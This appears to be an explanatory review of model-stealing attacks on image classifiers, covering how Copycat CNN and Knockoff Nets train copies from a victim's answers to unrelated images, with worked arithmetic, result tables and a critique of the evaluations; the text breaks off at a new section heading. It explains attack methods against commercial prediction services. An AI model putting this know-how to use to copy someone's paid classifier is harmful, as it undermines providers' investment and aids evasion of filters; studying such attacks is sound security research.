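# Copying Image Classifiers by Querying Them with Unrelated Natural Images

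## Copying an image classifier through its answers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as several bird species or five grades of eye disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers gather example pictures, pay people to label each one with the right class, and run a training procedure that changes the weights in small steps until the network's output fits the labels. This costs money, so many companies keep the finished network on their own servers and charge customers a small fee to classify each picture they upload.

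This arrangement hides the weights but not the behaviour. In model stealing, also known as model extraction, an attacker collects many predictions from a classifier and trains a second network on them. The attacked classifier is called the victim, and the attacker's network is called the copy, substitute, surrogate, knockoff or copycat. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) and *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reported that the images an attacker sends need have little to do with the victim's task.

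The motives for copying a classifier are mostly commercial. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that someone with a copy can stop paying for each prediction, which undermines providers who hope to recover training costs through fees. They also noted a security risk, since someone with a copy of a spam or malware filter can search it at leisure for inputs that get past the original.

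### What the attacker sees and does not see

Suppose a service recognises three kinds of bird: sparrow, gull and heron. For each picture the network computes one raw score per class, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities for the listed classes always add up to 1, so such a classifier cannot reject a picture unless its operator adds a separate check. Even a photograph of a teapot gets probabilities for sparrow, gull and heron, and the attack with unrelated images depends on this.

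Services differ in how much of the result they return. With probability output, the customer receives the whole vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while with label-only output the customer receives only "sparrow". *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 attacks on image classifiers, adds a third type, in which the service also marks the regions of the picture that most influenced the prediction.

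Orekondy and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture (the layout of its network) or training settings, does not have the images the developer used for training and testing, and does not know what the classes mean. The attacker sees only a list of K numbers. Position 17 might stand for the indigo bunting or for a type of kitchen, and the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the number in that position either way. Not knowing what the classes mean is a worst case, since commercial services normally return the class names.

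The attacker is otherwise assumed to be well equipped. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the Knockoff Nets attack, lists the remaining assumptions: the service returns a complete probability vector for every query, the attacker has unlimited memory and computing power, and the attacker can start from published, pre-trained networks. Correia-Silva and colleagues worked with less information per query, because their victims returned only labels. But they advise the attacker to prefer a published network from a field close to the victim's, which requires knowing what the victim is used for.

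These differences matter when comparing results. Oliynyk and colleagues found that few of the 47 papers state explicitly what their attacker knows, and that some of those that do so then run experiments under different conditions.

### Query, then train

The attacker first picks B images, where B is the query budget, sends each to the victim and stores the answers. The stored pairs of image and answer form the transfer set. The attacker may draw the images at random from a large collection or use earlier answers to guide later choices, a problem close to active learning, which studies which examples are most worth labelling. The attacker then chooses an architecture and trains the copy on the transfer set as if the victim's answers were correct labels. The procedure requires no special access and is now a standard tool. For example, the experiments in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model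 Multiplicity* (2026) run Knockoff Nets through the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library.

The copy usually starts from pretrained weights, which come from earlier training on a large public dataset. A network that starts from random weights needs a great many images before it can detect edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any visual task. The usual choice of dataset is ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs whose best-known subset has 1.2 million images in 1,000 everyday categories. In the procedure Correia-Silva and colleagues describe, the attacker loads the pretrained weights into every layer except the last, gives the last layer random weights and one output for each of the victim's classes, and continues training on the transfer set. Oliynyk and colleagues argue in their survey that earlier work overlooked pretrained weights as a form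 of knowledge. If the public dataset resembles the victim's training data, the copy begins with an advantage that did not come from querying the victim.

What the attacker sends can stand in different relations to the victim's task. For the bird service, the most useful images would seem to be the victim's own training images, the very photographs of sparrows, gulls and herons that the developer collected and labelled. An outsider will seldom have these. Problem-domain images are other photographs of birds, perhaps from a birdwatching forum, which share the subject but not the source. Unrelated natural images are real photographs that somebody gathered without regard to birds at all: kitchens, trucks, dogs, teapots. (Some attackers have no photographs and generate artificial pictures instead, which is a separate line of research.)

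The attacker collects "unrelated" images without regard to the victim's classes, but some may still fit them. Orekondy and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing lists of classes. The 1,000 ImageNet categories covered 1% of the classes of a victim that distinguished 200 bird species, 42% of those of a victim that recognised 256 kinds of common object, and none of those of a victim that graded eye disease. We therefore learn less about truly unrelated images from an experiment on common objects than from one on eye scans.

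Researchers have studied some of these sources more than others. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tabulated 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, some of which used several sources. About 49% used unrelated images, 33% original data, 27% artificial images and 18% problem-domain images. Oliynyk and colleagues consider the last share too low, since images of most subjects are now easy to find and an attacker with problem-domain images may be the most threatening.

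### The training loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the copy's output lies from the victim's answer, so that each step can reduce it. This number is the loss. Orekondy and colleagues use cross-entropy, with the victim's probabilities as weights. If the victim returns probabilities p₁, …, p_K for an image and the copy returns q₁, …, q_K, then

L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + p_K ln q_K)

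For the teapot image, the victim returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the half-trained copy returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The loss is the sum of 0.7 × 0.693, 0.2 × 1.204 and 0.1 × 1.609, which is about 0.887. Its minimum is about 0.802, reached when the copy returns exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so only the difference of 0.085 reflects disagreement between the networks.

With label-only output, the attacker knows only that the top class is "sparrow" and has to treat the answer as (1, 0, 0). The loss is then −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. This smaller loss does not mean a better copy, because the minimum is now zero, which the copy would reach only by giving sparrow a probability of 1. For this loss, the correction to each raw score is proportional to the difference between the victim's probability and the copy's. Probability output raises the sparrow score by 0.2 units and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. Label-only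 output raises it by 0.5 and lowers the others by 0.3 and 0.2, and it would keep raising the sparrow score even after the copy matched the victim perfectly. It also omits that the victim's output for this teapot puts gull ahead of heron. Among the 44 papers that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tabulated, every one that compared the two kinds of output got better copies from probabilities.

### Distillation, the legitimate relative

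Training one network on another's outputs was an established technique before anyone used it to steal models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called it distillation. A large "teacher" network, too slow or computationally demanding to deploy, supplies the training targets for a small "student". They attribute the method's success to the information in the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong classes. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to be mistaken for one than for a carrot. A student that reproduces these ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities.

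In an experiment close to the question of unrelated images, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's transfer set, so the student trained only on the teacher's outputs for the other nine digits. It then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because training had left the constant that the last layer adds to the score for class 3 too low. Once the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. The small probabilities of 3 that the teacher gave to images of other digits had been enough for the student to learn to recognize threes. The experiment is a limited precedent because the transfer set still consisted of handwritten digits, and the researchers chose the size of the correction using the test set, which an attacker does not have.

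Ordinary distillation and model stealing differ mainly in who does the training. The distiller normally owns the teacher, can read its raw scores, and has the original training images with their true labels, so the usual distillation loss compares the student with both the true labels and the teacher. An attacker can use only the comparison with the teacher. Unrelated query images have no true label among the teacher's classes anyway. For example, a photo of a teapot has no correct label in a classifier of sparrows, gulls and herons.

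Distillers also soften the teacher's output by dividing all raw scores by a "temperature" before the softmax. At temperature 2, probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), so the smaller ones count for more. Orekondy and colleagues trained on the probabilities as the victim returned them, which amounts to a temperature of 1. Unrounded probabilities determine the raw scores up to a constant added to all of them, so an attacker could in principle soften them afterwards. Distillation is meant to produce a smaller network, but an attacker has no reason to keep the copy small.

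### Accuracy, relative accuracy and fidelity

To judge a copy, researchers run it and the victim on test images from the victim's own task, with known correct classes. For the bird service, suppose there are 100 photographs of birds with these results:

| Victim | Copy | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 70 |
| right | wrong | 10 |
| wrong | right | 8 |
| wrong | wrong, same class as the victim | 5 |
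| wrong | wrong, different class from the victim | 7 |

Accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly, which is 80% for the victim and 78% for the copy. Relative accuracy is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's, or 0.975. Fidelity is the share of images on which the two networks return the same class, whether right or wrong. They agree on the 70 images that both get right and on the 5 where they make the same mistake, so fidelity is 75%.

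A copy can be nearly as accurate as the victim and still have low fidelity, meaning that the two often disagree. Two networks with accuracies of 80% and 78% on 100 images could agree on as few as 58 of them or as many as 98. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a copy may predict the true labels better than the victim does while matching it poorly. Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) links accuracy to theft, where the attacker wants a working product, and fidelity to reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to study the victim's weaknesses.

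According to the same work, a copy that learns from answers cannot reach perfect fidelity, because small random variations in training, some of them from the graphics processor, prevent anyone from training the same network twice. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings and still reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

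Relative accuracy also needs care because blind guessing scores above zero. Orekondy and colleagues' victim model for eye disease was right on 58.1% of a test set with five equally common classes. Guessing gets 20% of that set right, a relative accuracy of 0.34. Terminology can also be misleading, especially in older papers. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, use "extraction accuracy" to mean fidelity as defined above.

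### What earlier attacks had achieved

Before 2018, the successful extractions were of much simpler models. Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regressions, which have one parameter per input feature plus one, by treating each returned probability as an equation in the unknown parameters; 41 queries were enough on average. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave 99.96% agreement on test inputs. Their random queries worked despite coming from outside the task, but only because the models were small enough to solve for and the attacker knew or guessed the type of model. ResNet-34, a common image network, has about 21 million parameters, and Orekondy and colleagues got no better than chance when they tried this approach on their victim models. The attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trained substitutes for neural networks,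 but it started with a set of initial points, added synthetic variations of them, and aimed to find inputs that would fool the victim. Correia-Silva and colleagues report that such substitutes reached about 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, an easy task. These results gave little reason to expect that querying a deep bird classifier with photos of teapots and trucks would produce a working copy.

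## The first demonstrations: Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets

Correia-Silva and colleagues got the idea of using unrelated images from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person notices nothing although the classifier changes its answer. They inferred from these pictures that a classifier can operate on kinds of images it wasn't built for, and conjectured that a second network could learn the task without any images of the original kind. This reasoning is loose, because even if a classifier returns an answer for every picture, its answers to pictures of trucks and kitchens may not show how it separates an angry face from a sad one. The case therefore rests on experiments. They ran three on victim classifiers they had trained themselves and also attacked a commercial service.

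### One label each for 3.4 million photographs

Copycat CNN drew its unrelated images from two releases of ImageNet (3,297,259 pictures) and from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes (123,403 pictures), for a total of 3,420,662. It discarded the original labels, sent every picture to the victim and recorded only the top class. The victim and the copy were both VGG-16, a network with sixteen layers of weights, which made the comparison easier. Each copy trained for at most five passes through its transfer set.

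One victim sorted faces into seven expressions (fear, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise, happiness and neutral). Another sorted small photographs into the nine object classes that the standard collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share. The last decided whether a satellite image contained a pedestrian crossing. In each task, the researchers used separate images for training the victim, for testing, and for the attacker's smaller problem-domain set. The three sets of faces came from different published collections. For objects, the victim's training and test images came from CIFAR-10, and the attacker's from STL-10. For crossings, the victim's training and test images came from Europe, and the attacker's from America and Asia.

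Correia-Silva and colleagues then compared five networks per task. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent, computed for each class and then averaged so that every class counts equally.

| Training images and labels | Expressions (7 classes) | Objects (9 classes) | Crossings (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim: its own images, correct labels | 88.7 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Baseline: problem-domain images, correct labels | 82.5 | 82.1 | 92.8 |
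| Copy: problem-domain images, victim's labels | 83.4 | 90.0 | 94.9 |
| Copy: unrelated images, victim's labels | 83.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Copy: unrelated images, then problem-domain images, victim's labels | 87.4 | 94.0 | 95.1 |

With unrelated images alone, the copies reached relative accuracies of 0.94, 0.99 and 0.99. They did this from labels only.

The baseline represents an honest competitor who gathers a modest set of images from the right field, pays for correct labels, and trains the same architecture from the same pretrained weights, without querying anyone's model. If a copy did no better than that, the queries would have been wasted. Every copy beat the baseline, but by very different margins. The copy made from unrelated images led by 11.9 points on objects, 2.2 on crossings and 0.5 on expressions. In a longer version of the work, Correia-Silva and colleagues report 1,236 images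 in the expression test set, so the half-point lead there is about six faces, which is effectively a tie.

Part of the copy's lead over the baseline may come from the choice of test images. For objects and crossings, the test images came from the same source as the victim's training data, while the baseline was trained on STL-10 or on images from another continent. The victim's labels pass some of what it learned from that source to the copy, but the baseline doesn't have those labels. For expressions, the test faces came from a collection that neither the victim nor the baseline had trained on, and the copy's lead almost vanished. Three tasks are too few to settle whether the test images explain the difference.

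The rows for problem-domain images show the value of the victim's labels more clearly, because they differ only in their labels. Using the victim's labels instead of the correct ones raised accuracy by 7.9 points on objects, 2.1 on crossings and 0.9 on expressions. Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that reproducing the victim's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more for making a copy than having correct labels.

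### How large and how unrelated the pool was

The table compares image sets of very different sizes, so it does not show that one unrelated photograph is as useful to the attacker as one photograph of a face. For facial expressions, the problem-domain set had 65,660 images and the unrelated set was 52 times as large. The gap in distinct photographs was larger still, because Correia-Silva and colleagues enlarged their small sets with altered versions of each picture (rotated, blurred, cropped and so on). They used 22 kinds of alteration and made three versions of each kind, so each original became 67 images, counting itself. Since 65,660 is exactly 67 times 980, the problem-domain set seems to derive from 980 photographs. If so, 980 distinct photographs of faces gave a copy with 83.4% accuracy, and 3.4 million distinct unrelated ones gave a copy with 83.0%.

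The unrelated pool was also about sixty times as large as the victim's training set for expressions, which the longer version lists at 55,629 images. This need not be a problem for an attacker if queries are cheap. But the experiment tested only whether a very large number of unrelated images is enough, and did not establish how many are needed.

The ratio was smaller for objects. The longer version lists 269,100 problem-domain images for that task and about 3.09 million unrelated ones, a factor of 11 or 12. The copy trained on unrelated images scored 94.0%, against 90.0% for the copy trained on problem-domain images. But the "unrelated" pool overlapped with the task's nine classes, which are aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, dozens of kinds of bird, and several kinds of car, truck and ship, and COCO has many of the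 same things in everyday settings. The attacker discarded the original labels but kept the images, and the victim model labeled them again. The attack on this task therefore comes close to using problem-domain images, and its high score gives the least evidence of how well truly unrelated images work.

Crossings are a better test in this respect, since ground-level photographs of dogs and teapots look nothing like satellite images of streets. The copy trained on unrelated images came within a percentage point of the victim on this task. But the task has only two classes, and a network that started from ImageNet weights and was trained on a modest number of labelled satellite images already reached 92.8%. The facial expression task lies somewhere in between, since people are common in COCO's photographs but seldom appear in the tight frontal crops of an expression dataset. The copy fell furthest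 behind the victim on this task.

Adding problem-domain images after the unrelated ones raised accuracy from 83.0% to 87.4% on expressions, by 0.1 points on crossings, and not at all on objects. This may be because the object pool already contained the relevant pictures and the crossing task left little room for improvement.

Most of the face collections were in greyscale, and in preliminary trials copies trained on colour images did about 2% worse, so the researchers converted all the unrelated images to greyscale for the face task. In these trials they also tried giving the transfer set the same proportion of each class as the victim's training data, but this did not help. A victim's labels for unrelated images are spread unevenly across its classes, so matching the proportions meant discarding more than 40% of the images. The researchers suspected that this loss outweighed any benefit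 from balancing.

### The journal extension

Correia-Silva and colleagues acknowledged that their 2018 study covered few tasks and that those tasks had few classes. Their 2021 extension, published in the journal *Pattern Recognition*, covers seven tasks. It keeps expression and object recognition and adds handwritten digits, house numbers, pedestrian detection, traffic signs with 30 classes and human actions with 101. They report that querying with unrelated images produced effective copies for a variety of these tasks, even though the copied model returned only labels.

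The 2021 extension also gave the attacker less information than in 2018. Image networks often subtract the average of all training images from each input, and the 2018 copies used this average as if the attacker knew it. A company would normally keep it inside the service, so the 2021 copies did without it. The researchers also removed duplicate images from the pool, leaving 3,088,392, and balanced the classes by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones.

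Correia-Silva and colleagues also ran an experiment meant to show why the attack works. They took 100 of the victim's training images per class and recorded the 4,096 numbers that represent each image in the victim's second-to-last layer. For each training image, they picked three unrelated images that lay nearby in this representation and had received the same label from the victim. They then mapped the images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. On the maps for digits and expressions, the unrelated images lay next to training images of the same class but were more spread out. The researchers took this as support for their view that unrelated images cover the region of the victim's representation that matters.

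The maps are weaker evidence than they look. Correia-Silva and colleagues chose the unrelated images because they were neighbours of the training images, so some closeness was guaranteed. They also rescaled the two groups separately, each by its own mean and spread, which removes any overall shift between them. The maps do support the claim that the victim represents some of about 200,000 unrelated pictures roughly as it represents digits or faces. But we can't tell from the maps how many such pictures there are, or whether the copy learned mainly from them.

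### Knockoff Nets: four victims and a limited budget

Orekondy and colleagues tested unrelated images under conditions that were mostly harder for the attacker. Their victims had up to 256 classes, and the main comparisons allowed 60,000 queries, about one fifty-seventh as many as Copycat CNN used. However, the victims returned a probability for every class, which made the attack easier.

Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims, naming each after its dataset and number of classes. Caltech256 recognises common objects, CUBS200 recognises bird species, and Indoor67 recognises indoor scenes. Diabetic5 grades diabetic damage in photographs of the retina on a five-step scale, from none to "proliferative", the most advanced. All four were ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights.

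The attacker drew images at random from one of several pools. ILSVRC is a subset of ImageNet with 1.2 million images. OpenImages is a collection of Flickr photographs. The researchers took up to 2,000 for each of 600 categories, which gave about 535,000 usable images. The third pool, D² ("dataset of datasets"), combines ILSVRC, OpenImages and the training images of all four victims, for a total of 2.2 million images. It simulates an attacker whose collection includes everything. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies on the victim's own training images.

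The researchers counted by hand how many of a victim's classes each pool covered. They considered a class covered if the pool had a category with the same or a narrower meaning, so "Maltese dog" in the pool would cover "dog" in the victim.

| Victim | Training images | Test images | Classes covered by ILSVRC | Classes covered by OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 23,300 | 6,400 | 108 (42%) | 114 (44%) |
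| CUBS200 | 6,000 | 5,800 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Indoor67 | 14,300 | 1,300 | 10 (15%) | 4 (6%) |
| Diabetic5 | 34,100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Orekondy and colleagues call these figures a soft lower bound. ILSVRC has a single category "hummingbird", while CUBS200 distinguishes three species. Their count treats all three as uncovered because the attacker has no labels that would tell them apart. But the victim supplies the labels, so the attacker only needs pictures of hummingbirds, which the pool contains. The 1% for birds therefore measures how far the category names match, and an attacker who sends ILSVRC images to the bird classifier still sends many pictures of birds.

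### Results with 60,000 random queries

The next table gives each copy's accuracy in per cent, with relative accuracy in brackets. The copies trained on the victim's own images used only one query per image.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy from the victim's own training images | Copy from D² | Copy from ILSVRC | Copy from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8 | 82.6 (1.05) | 76.6 (0.97) | 75.4 (0.96) | 73.6 (0.93) |
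| CUBS200 | 76.5 | 70.3 (0.92) | 68.3 (0.89) | 68.0 (0.89) | 65.6 (0.86) |
| Indoor67 | 74.9 | 74.4 (0.99) | 68.3 (0.91) | 66.5 (0.89) | 69.9 (0.93) |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1 | 54.3 (0.93) | 48.9 (0.84) | 47.7 (0.82) | 47.0 (0.81) |

Copies made by querying the victim with images from ILSVRC or OpenImages reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the victim's accuracy. On Caltech256, the copy trained on the victim's own training images was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the victim. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the regularizing effect of training on probabilities.

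The column for the victim's own images shows how much accuracy the attack loses even with ideal queries. For birds, the copy trained with ILSVRC images trails the victim by 8.5 points, but the copy trained with the victim's own training images already trails by 6.2. Using unrelated images therefore loses only 2.3 points more, though it takes ten times as many queries. For indoor scenes, the copy trained with the victim's own images trails by half a point and the ILSVRC copy by 8.4, so nearly all the loss comes from using unrelated images. The familiar summary "0.89 of the victim's accuracy" applies to both ILSVRC copies and doesn't show this difference.

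With random queries, D² did barely better than the pools without the victim's data, even though it contains every image that trained the victim. The attacker draws 60,000 pictures out of 2.2 million, and the 6,000 training images of the bird classifier make up less than 0.3% of the pool, so a random draw should pick up around 160 of them. The other 59,800 or so queries are mostly ordinary ILSVRC and OpenImages photographs. Orekondy and colleagues also varied how much of the victim's data the pool contained and found that random querying did about equally well throughout. We can therefore learn little from random draws from D² about how useful relevant images are. The researchers' adaptive policy, which uses earlier answers to pick later queries, could find the relevant images and exploit them.

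Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large and diverse set of images makes a good transfer set, because the results with ILSVRC and OpenImages differed by at most 0.04 in relative accuracy. Two pools are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since both consist of ordinary photographs of objects, animals and places. The pool with the larger overlap was also not always the better one. OpenImages covers fewer of the Indoor67 classes than ILSVRC (6% against 15%), yet the copy trained on OpenImages scored 3.4 points higher. Part of that gap may be chance, since the Indoor67 test set has only about 1,300 images and the researchers give one figure per setting without a margin of error. Another possibility is that the Flickr photographs in OpenImages show more rooms in the background, even when they aren't labelled as indoor scenes.

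### How a copy can name a bird it has never seen

The copies recognised classes for which the pool had no category. One was a Caltech256 class for the cartoon character Homer Simpson. In an extended abstract of their paper, Orekondy and colleagues report that the copy correctly classified 92% of the test images of this class after learning only from pictures of other things. Overall, the copies did better on the victims' classes that had a counterpart in the pool, but performance on the others still exceeded 70%.

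A small example shows how this is possible. Take a classifier with two classes, a plain sparrow and a yellow, streaked warbler. Suppose that its last layer works from two features, each either 0 or 1, which register whether the picture contains yellow and whether it contains streaks. Let the warbler's raw score exceed the sparrow's by

d = 3 × yellow + 3 × streaks − 4

An attacker who receives both probabilities can recover this difference as d = ln(p_warbler / p_sparrow). The attacker now sends three pictures without a bird in them:

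| Picture | Yellow | Streaks | d | Probability of warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Lemon | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Zebra | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The wall gives the constant, −4. The lemon's d is 3 higher than the wall's, so the weight on yellow is 3, and the zebra gives the weight on streaks in the same way. A real warbler is both yellow and streaked, so a copy with these three numbers will give it d = 2 and a probability of 0.88. No query showed a warbler, and the victim never ranked "warbler" first. The same effect let Hinton and colleagues' student model recognise threes after training on the other nine digits.

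If the classifier returned only labels, all three pictures would be labeled "sparrow", and the attacker could not distinguish the lemon from the wall by their outputs. The attacker would also need pictures on the other side of the boundary, such as a wasp, which is yellow and striped and would be labeled "warbler". With enough varied pictures, some will fall on each side of every boundary, which probably helps explain why Copycat CNN could succeed with labels alone on tasks with few classes and millions of queries.

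Real networks have hundreds of features in the last layer, few of which have names, and the copy has to learn the features as well as the weights on them. Still, the published examples are similar. The Caltech256 victim gave one ILSVRC photograph a probability of 0.81 of being Homer Simpson, the bird victim gave another a probability of 0.95 of being a cactus wren, and the Diabetic5 victim classified a third as proliferative eye disease with a probability of 0.99. Orekondy and colleagues call these pairings semantically incoherent, meaning that a person would see no connection between the picture and the answer. The copy's errors on real test images were more sensible. For example, it classified a picture of Homer Simpson as Superman, another cartoon character, with a probability of 0.42 for Superman and 0.40 for Homer Simpson.

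The word "never" needs some caution, because Orekondy and colleagues established that a class was unseen by comparing category names and did not search the pictures. A photograph in ILSVRC's T-shirt category could have Homer Simpson printed on the shirt. The problem is larger for the birds, because the pool contains many birds with no species label, and these can provide information about plumage and beaks even if none belongs to the species in question. The example of the lemon and the zebra shows that a copy could do without such pictures, but the experiment does not show how much the bird copy relied on them.

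### Shared starting weights

In the example, the victim and the copy used the same two features, so the attacker only had to find the weights on them. The main experiments in both papers gave the attacker nearly the same advantage. In Copycat CNN, all networks for objects and crossings, including the victim, started from the same kind of ImageNet weights, and all networks for expressions started from a model trained to recognise faces. In Knockoff Nets, the victim and the copy were both ResNet-34 networks with ImageNet weights. The copy therefore started with nearly the same features that the victim had started with, and the victim's training had changed those features only to a limited extent.

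A real attacker would not know the victim's starting weights. ImageNet weights are common enough to be a reasonable guess, but it is harder to guess which face-recognition model a face service started from. Starting from ImageNet weights has a second advantage because the copy already has features suited to ImageNet pictures, so when it trains on these unrelated images, only the victim's answers are new to it.

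The main experiments in both papers cannot separate what the copy learned through queries from what it already had in its starting weights. Copycat CNN comes closer, because its baseline began from the same weights and was trained on a small set of correctly labelled images. That baseline reached 92.8% on crossings, which suggests that the weights and a small labelled set can achieve a lot. The nearest equivalent in Knockoff Nets is an appendix comparison with networks trained on the victim's own images and their correct labels, which an outsider would not have. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the later paper *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* found that Knockoff Nets performed well even when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, provided that both used pretrained networks.

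### Subtracting chance

Both papers express success mainly as relative accuracy, which gives credit for blind guessing, and gives more of it the fewer classes there are. With K equally common classes the chance level is 1/K, and the remedy is to subtract it from both accuracies before dividing:

corrected relative accuracy = (copy's accuracy − 1/K) / (victim's accuracy − 1/K)

With this correction, a copy that guesses scores 0 and a copy as accurate as its victim scores 1. Copycat CNN averages accuracy over classes, so guessing yields 1/K whatever the mix of test images. The test sets in Knockoff Nets are roughly balanced, so guessing yields about 1/K there too. Diabetic5's test set is exactly balanced, with 200 images for each grade. The following table gives the corrected scores for copies trained on unrelated images, using the ILSVRC figures for Knockoff Nets.

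| Victim | Chance level | Relative accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 14.3% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Objects | 11.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crossings | 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Caltech256 | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CUBS200 | 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Indoor67 | 1.5% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Diabetic5 | 20% | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Correcting for chance barely changes most entries. With 200 classes, chance accuracy is close to zero, and for crossings the copy's accuracy was so close to the victim's that even a chance level of 50% makes little difference. The crossing baseline, however, falls from 0.97 to 0.93, so the copy's lead over it is clearer than in the raw ratios.

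Diabetic5 is the exception. The copy is 47.7% accurate and the victim 58.1%, a ratio of 0.82. Guessing would score 20%, so the copy is only 27.7 points above chance and the victim 38.1, a ratio of 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.71 for the copy made with OpenImages. The ratio for the copy made with the victim's own retinal images drops less, from 0.93 to 0.90, so subtracting chance widens the gap between it and the first copy from 0.11 to 0.17.

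Diabetic5 is the only victim in Knockoff Nets for which neither pool had a matching class, and retinal scans look nothing like everyday photographs. It is therefore the task closest to a test of truly unrelated images, and it gave the poorest copy. Some of that may have other causes. The victim was weak to begin with, and its training data had thirty times as many images in the largest grade as in the smallest. Orekondy and colleagues gave rare grades extra weight when they trained the victim, which raised its accuracy by about 8 points, but they trained the copies without this weighting. However, the copy trained on the victim's own images had the same disadvantage and scored only 3.8 points below the victim, compared with 10.4 for the copy trained on ILSVRC images.

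The test set also has only 1,000 images. Sampling error alone puts a margin of about 3 points on either side of the copy's 47.7%, so the corrected figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.65 to 0.81. Even the lower end is far above guessing. It is remarkable that a network that saw no retinas while learning from the victim's answers could still grade them with some success, though it fell well short of a working copy.

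## Experiments on which query images work

The eye-disease classifier in Knockoff Nets differed from the other victims in many ways, so we cannot tell how much of its copy's shortfall came from the query images. Testing how far query images can depart from the victim's task requires changing the images while keeping the victim, the copy's training and the number of queries fixed. Several studies come close to this, using query images that range from other pictures of the victim's own classes to pictures unrelated to them.

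### Other pictures of the same classes

Oliynyk and colleagues' *Attackers Can Do Better* has the most systematic design. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The victims were a small network with 91.8% accuracy, a ResNet-34 trained from random weights (93.6%) and a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights (97.1%). All three returned only labels. The researchers attacked each victim with all 180 combinations of three copy architectures, three sources of query images, five query limits from 1,000 to 45,000 and four ways of choosing the queries.

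One source was CIFAR-10, the victim's original data. CINIC-10, another collection with the same ten classes, represented problem-domain images. The third set came from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy of the pretrained victim when the attacker picked the images at random.

| Queries | Original images | CINIC-10 | Synthetic images |
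|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 66.8 |
| 5,000 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 72.0 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 70.5 |
| 20,000 | 93.9 | 89.0 | 69.0 |
| 45,000 | 95.4 | 91.4 | 73.8 |

Even images of the right classes were much less useful when they came from another source. The copy trained on 45,000 CINIC-10 images was slightly worse than the copy trained on 10,000 original images. Synthetic images produced far worse copies, and sending more of them hardly helped. The copy trained on 45,000 synthetic images was worse than the copy trained on 1,000 original images.

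Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the images. The copy trained on 45,000 synthetic images scored 97.7% on 5,000 held-back synthetic images but only 73.8% on the real test images. The copy trained on CINIC-10 scored 77.5% on held-back images and 91.4% on the test images. The researchers concluded that the synthetic images were too easy, and that an attacker should look for images at least as complex as the victim's own. An attacker with easy images would also overestimate the copy, since only the held-back images are available for checking it. However, two image sources on one task are limited evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in more than complexity, since only the synthetic images came from a generator.

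The study did not test unrelated natural images, since all its image sources show the victim's ten classes. The researchers say their conclusion needs further investigation for images from outside the task. They also list earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One attacked a victim with 90.5% accuracy, using 8,000 label-only queries for each kind of image, and its copies reached 59.0% accuracy with original images and 31.2% with unrelated ones. Other attacks in the list did much better with unrelated images, reaching 71.7% with 8,400 queries and 80% to 83% with 30,000. Knowing only that the images are unrelated therefore helps little in predicting the copy's accuracy.

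### Ultrasound frames from other patients

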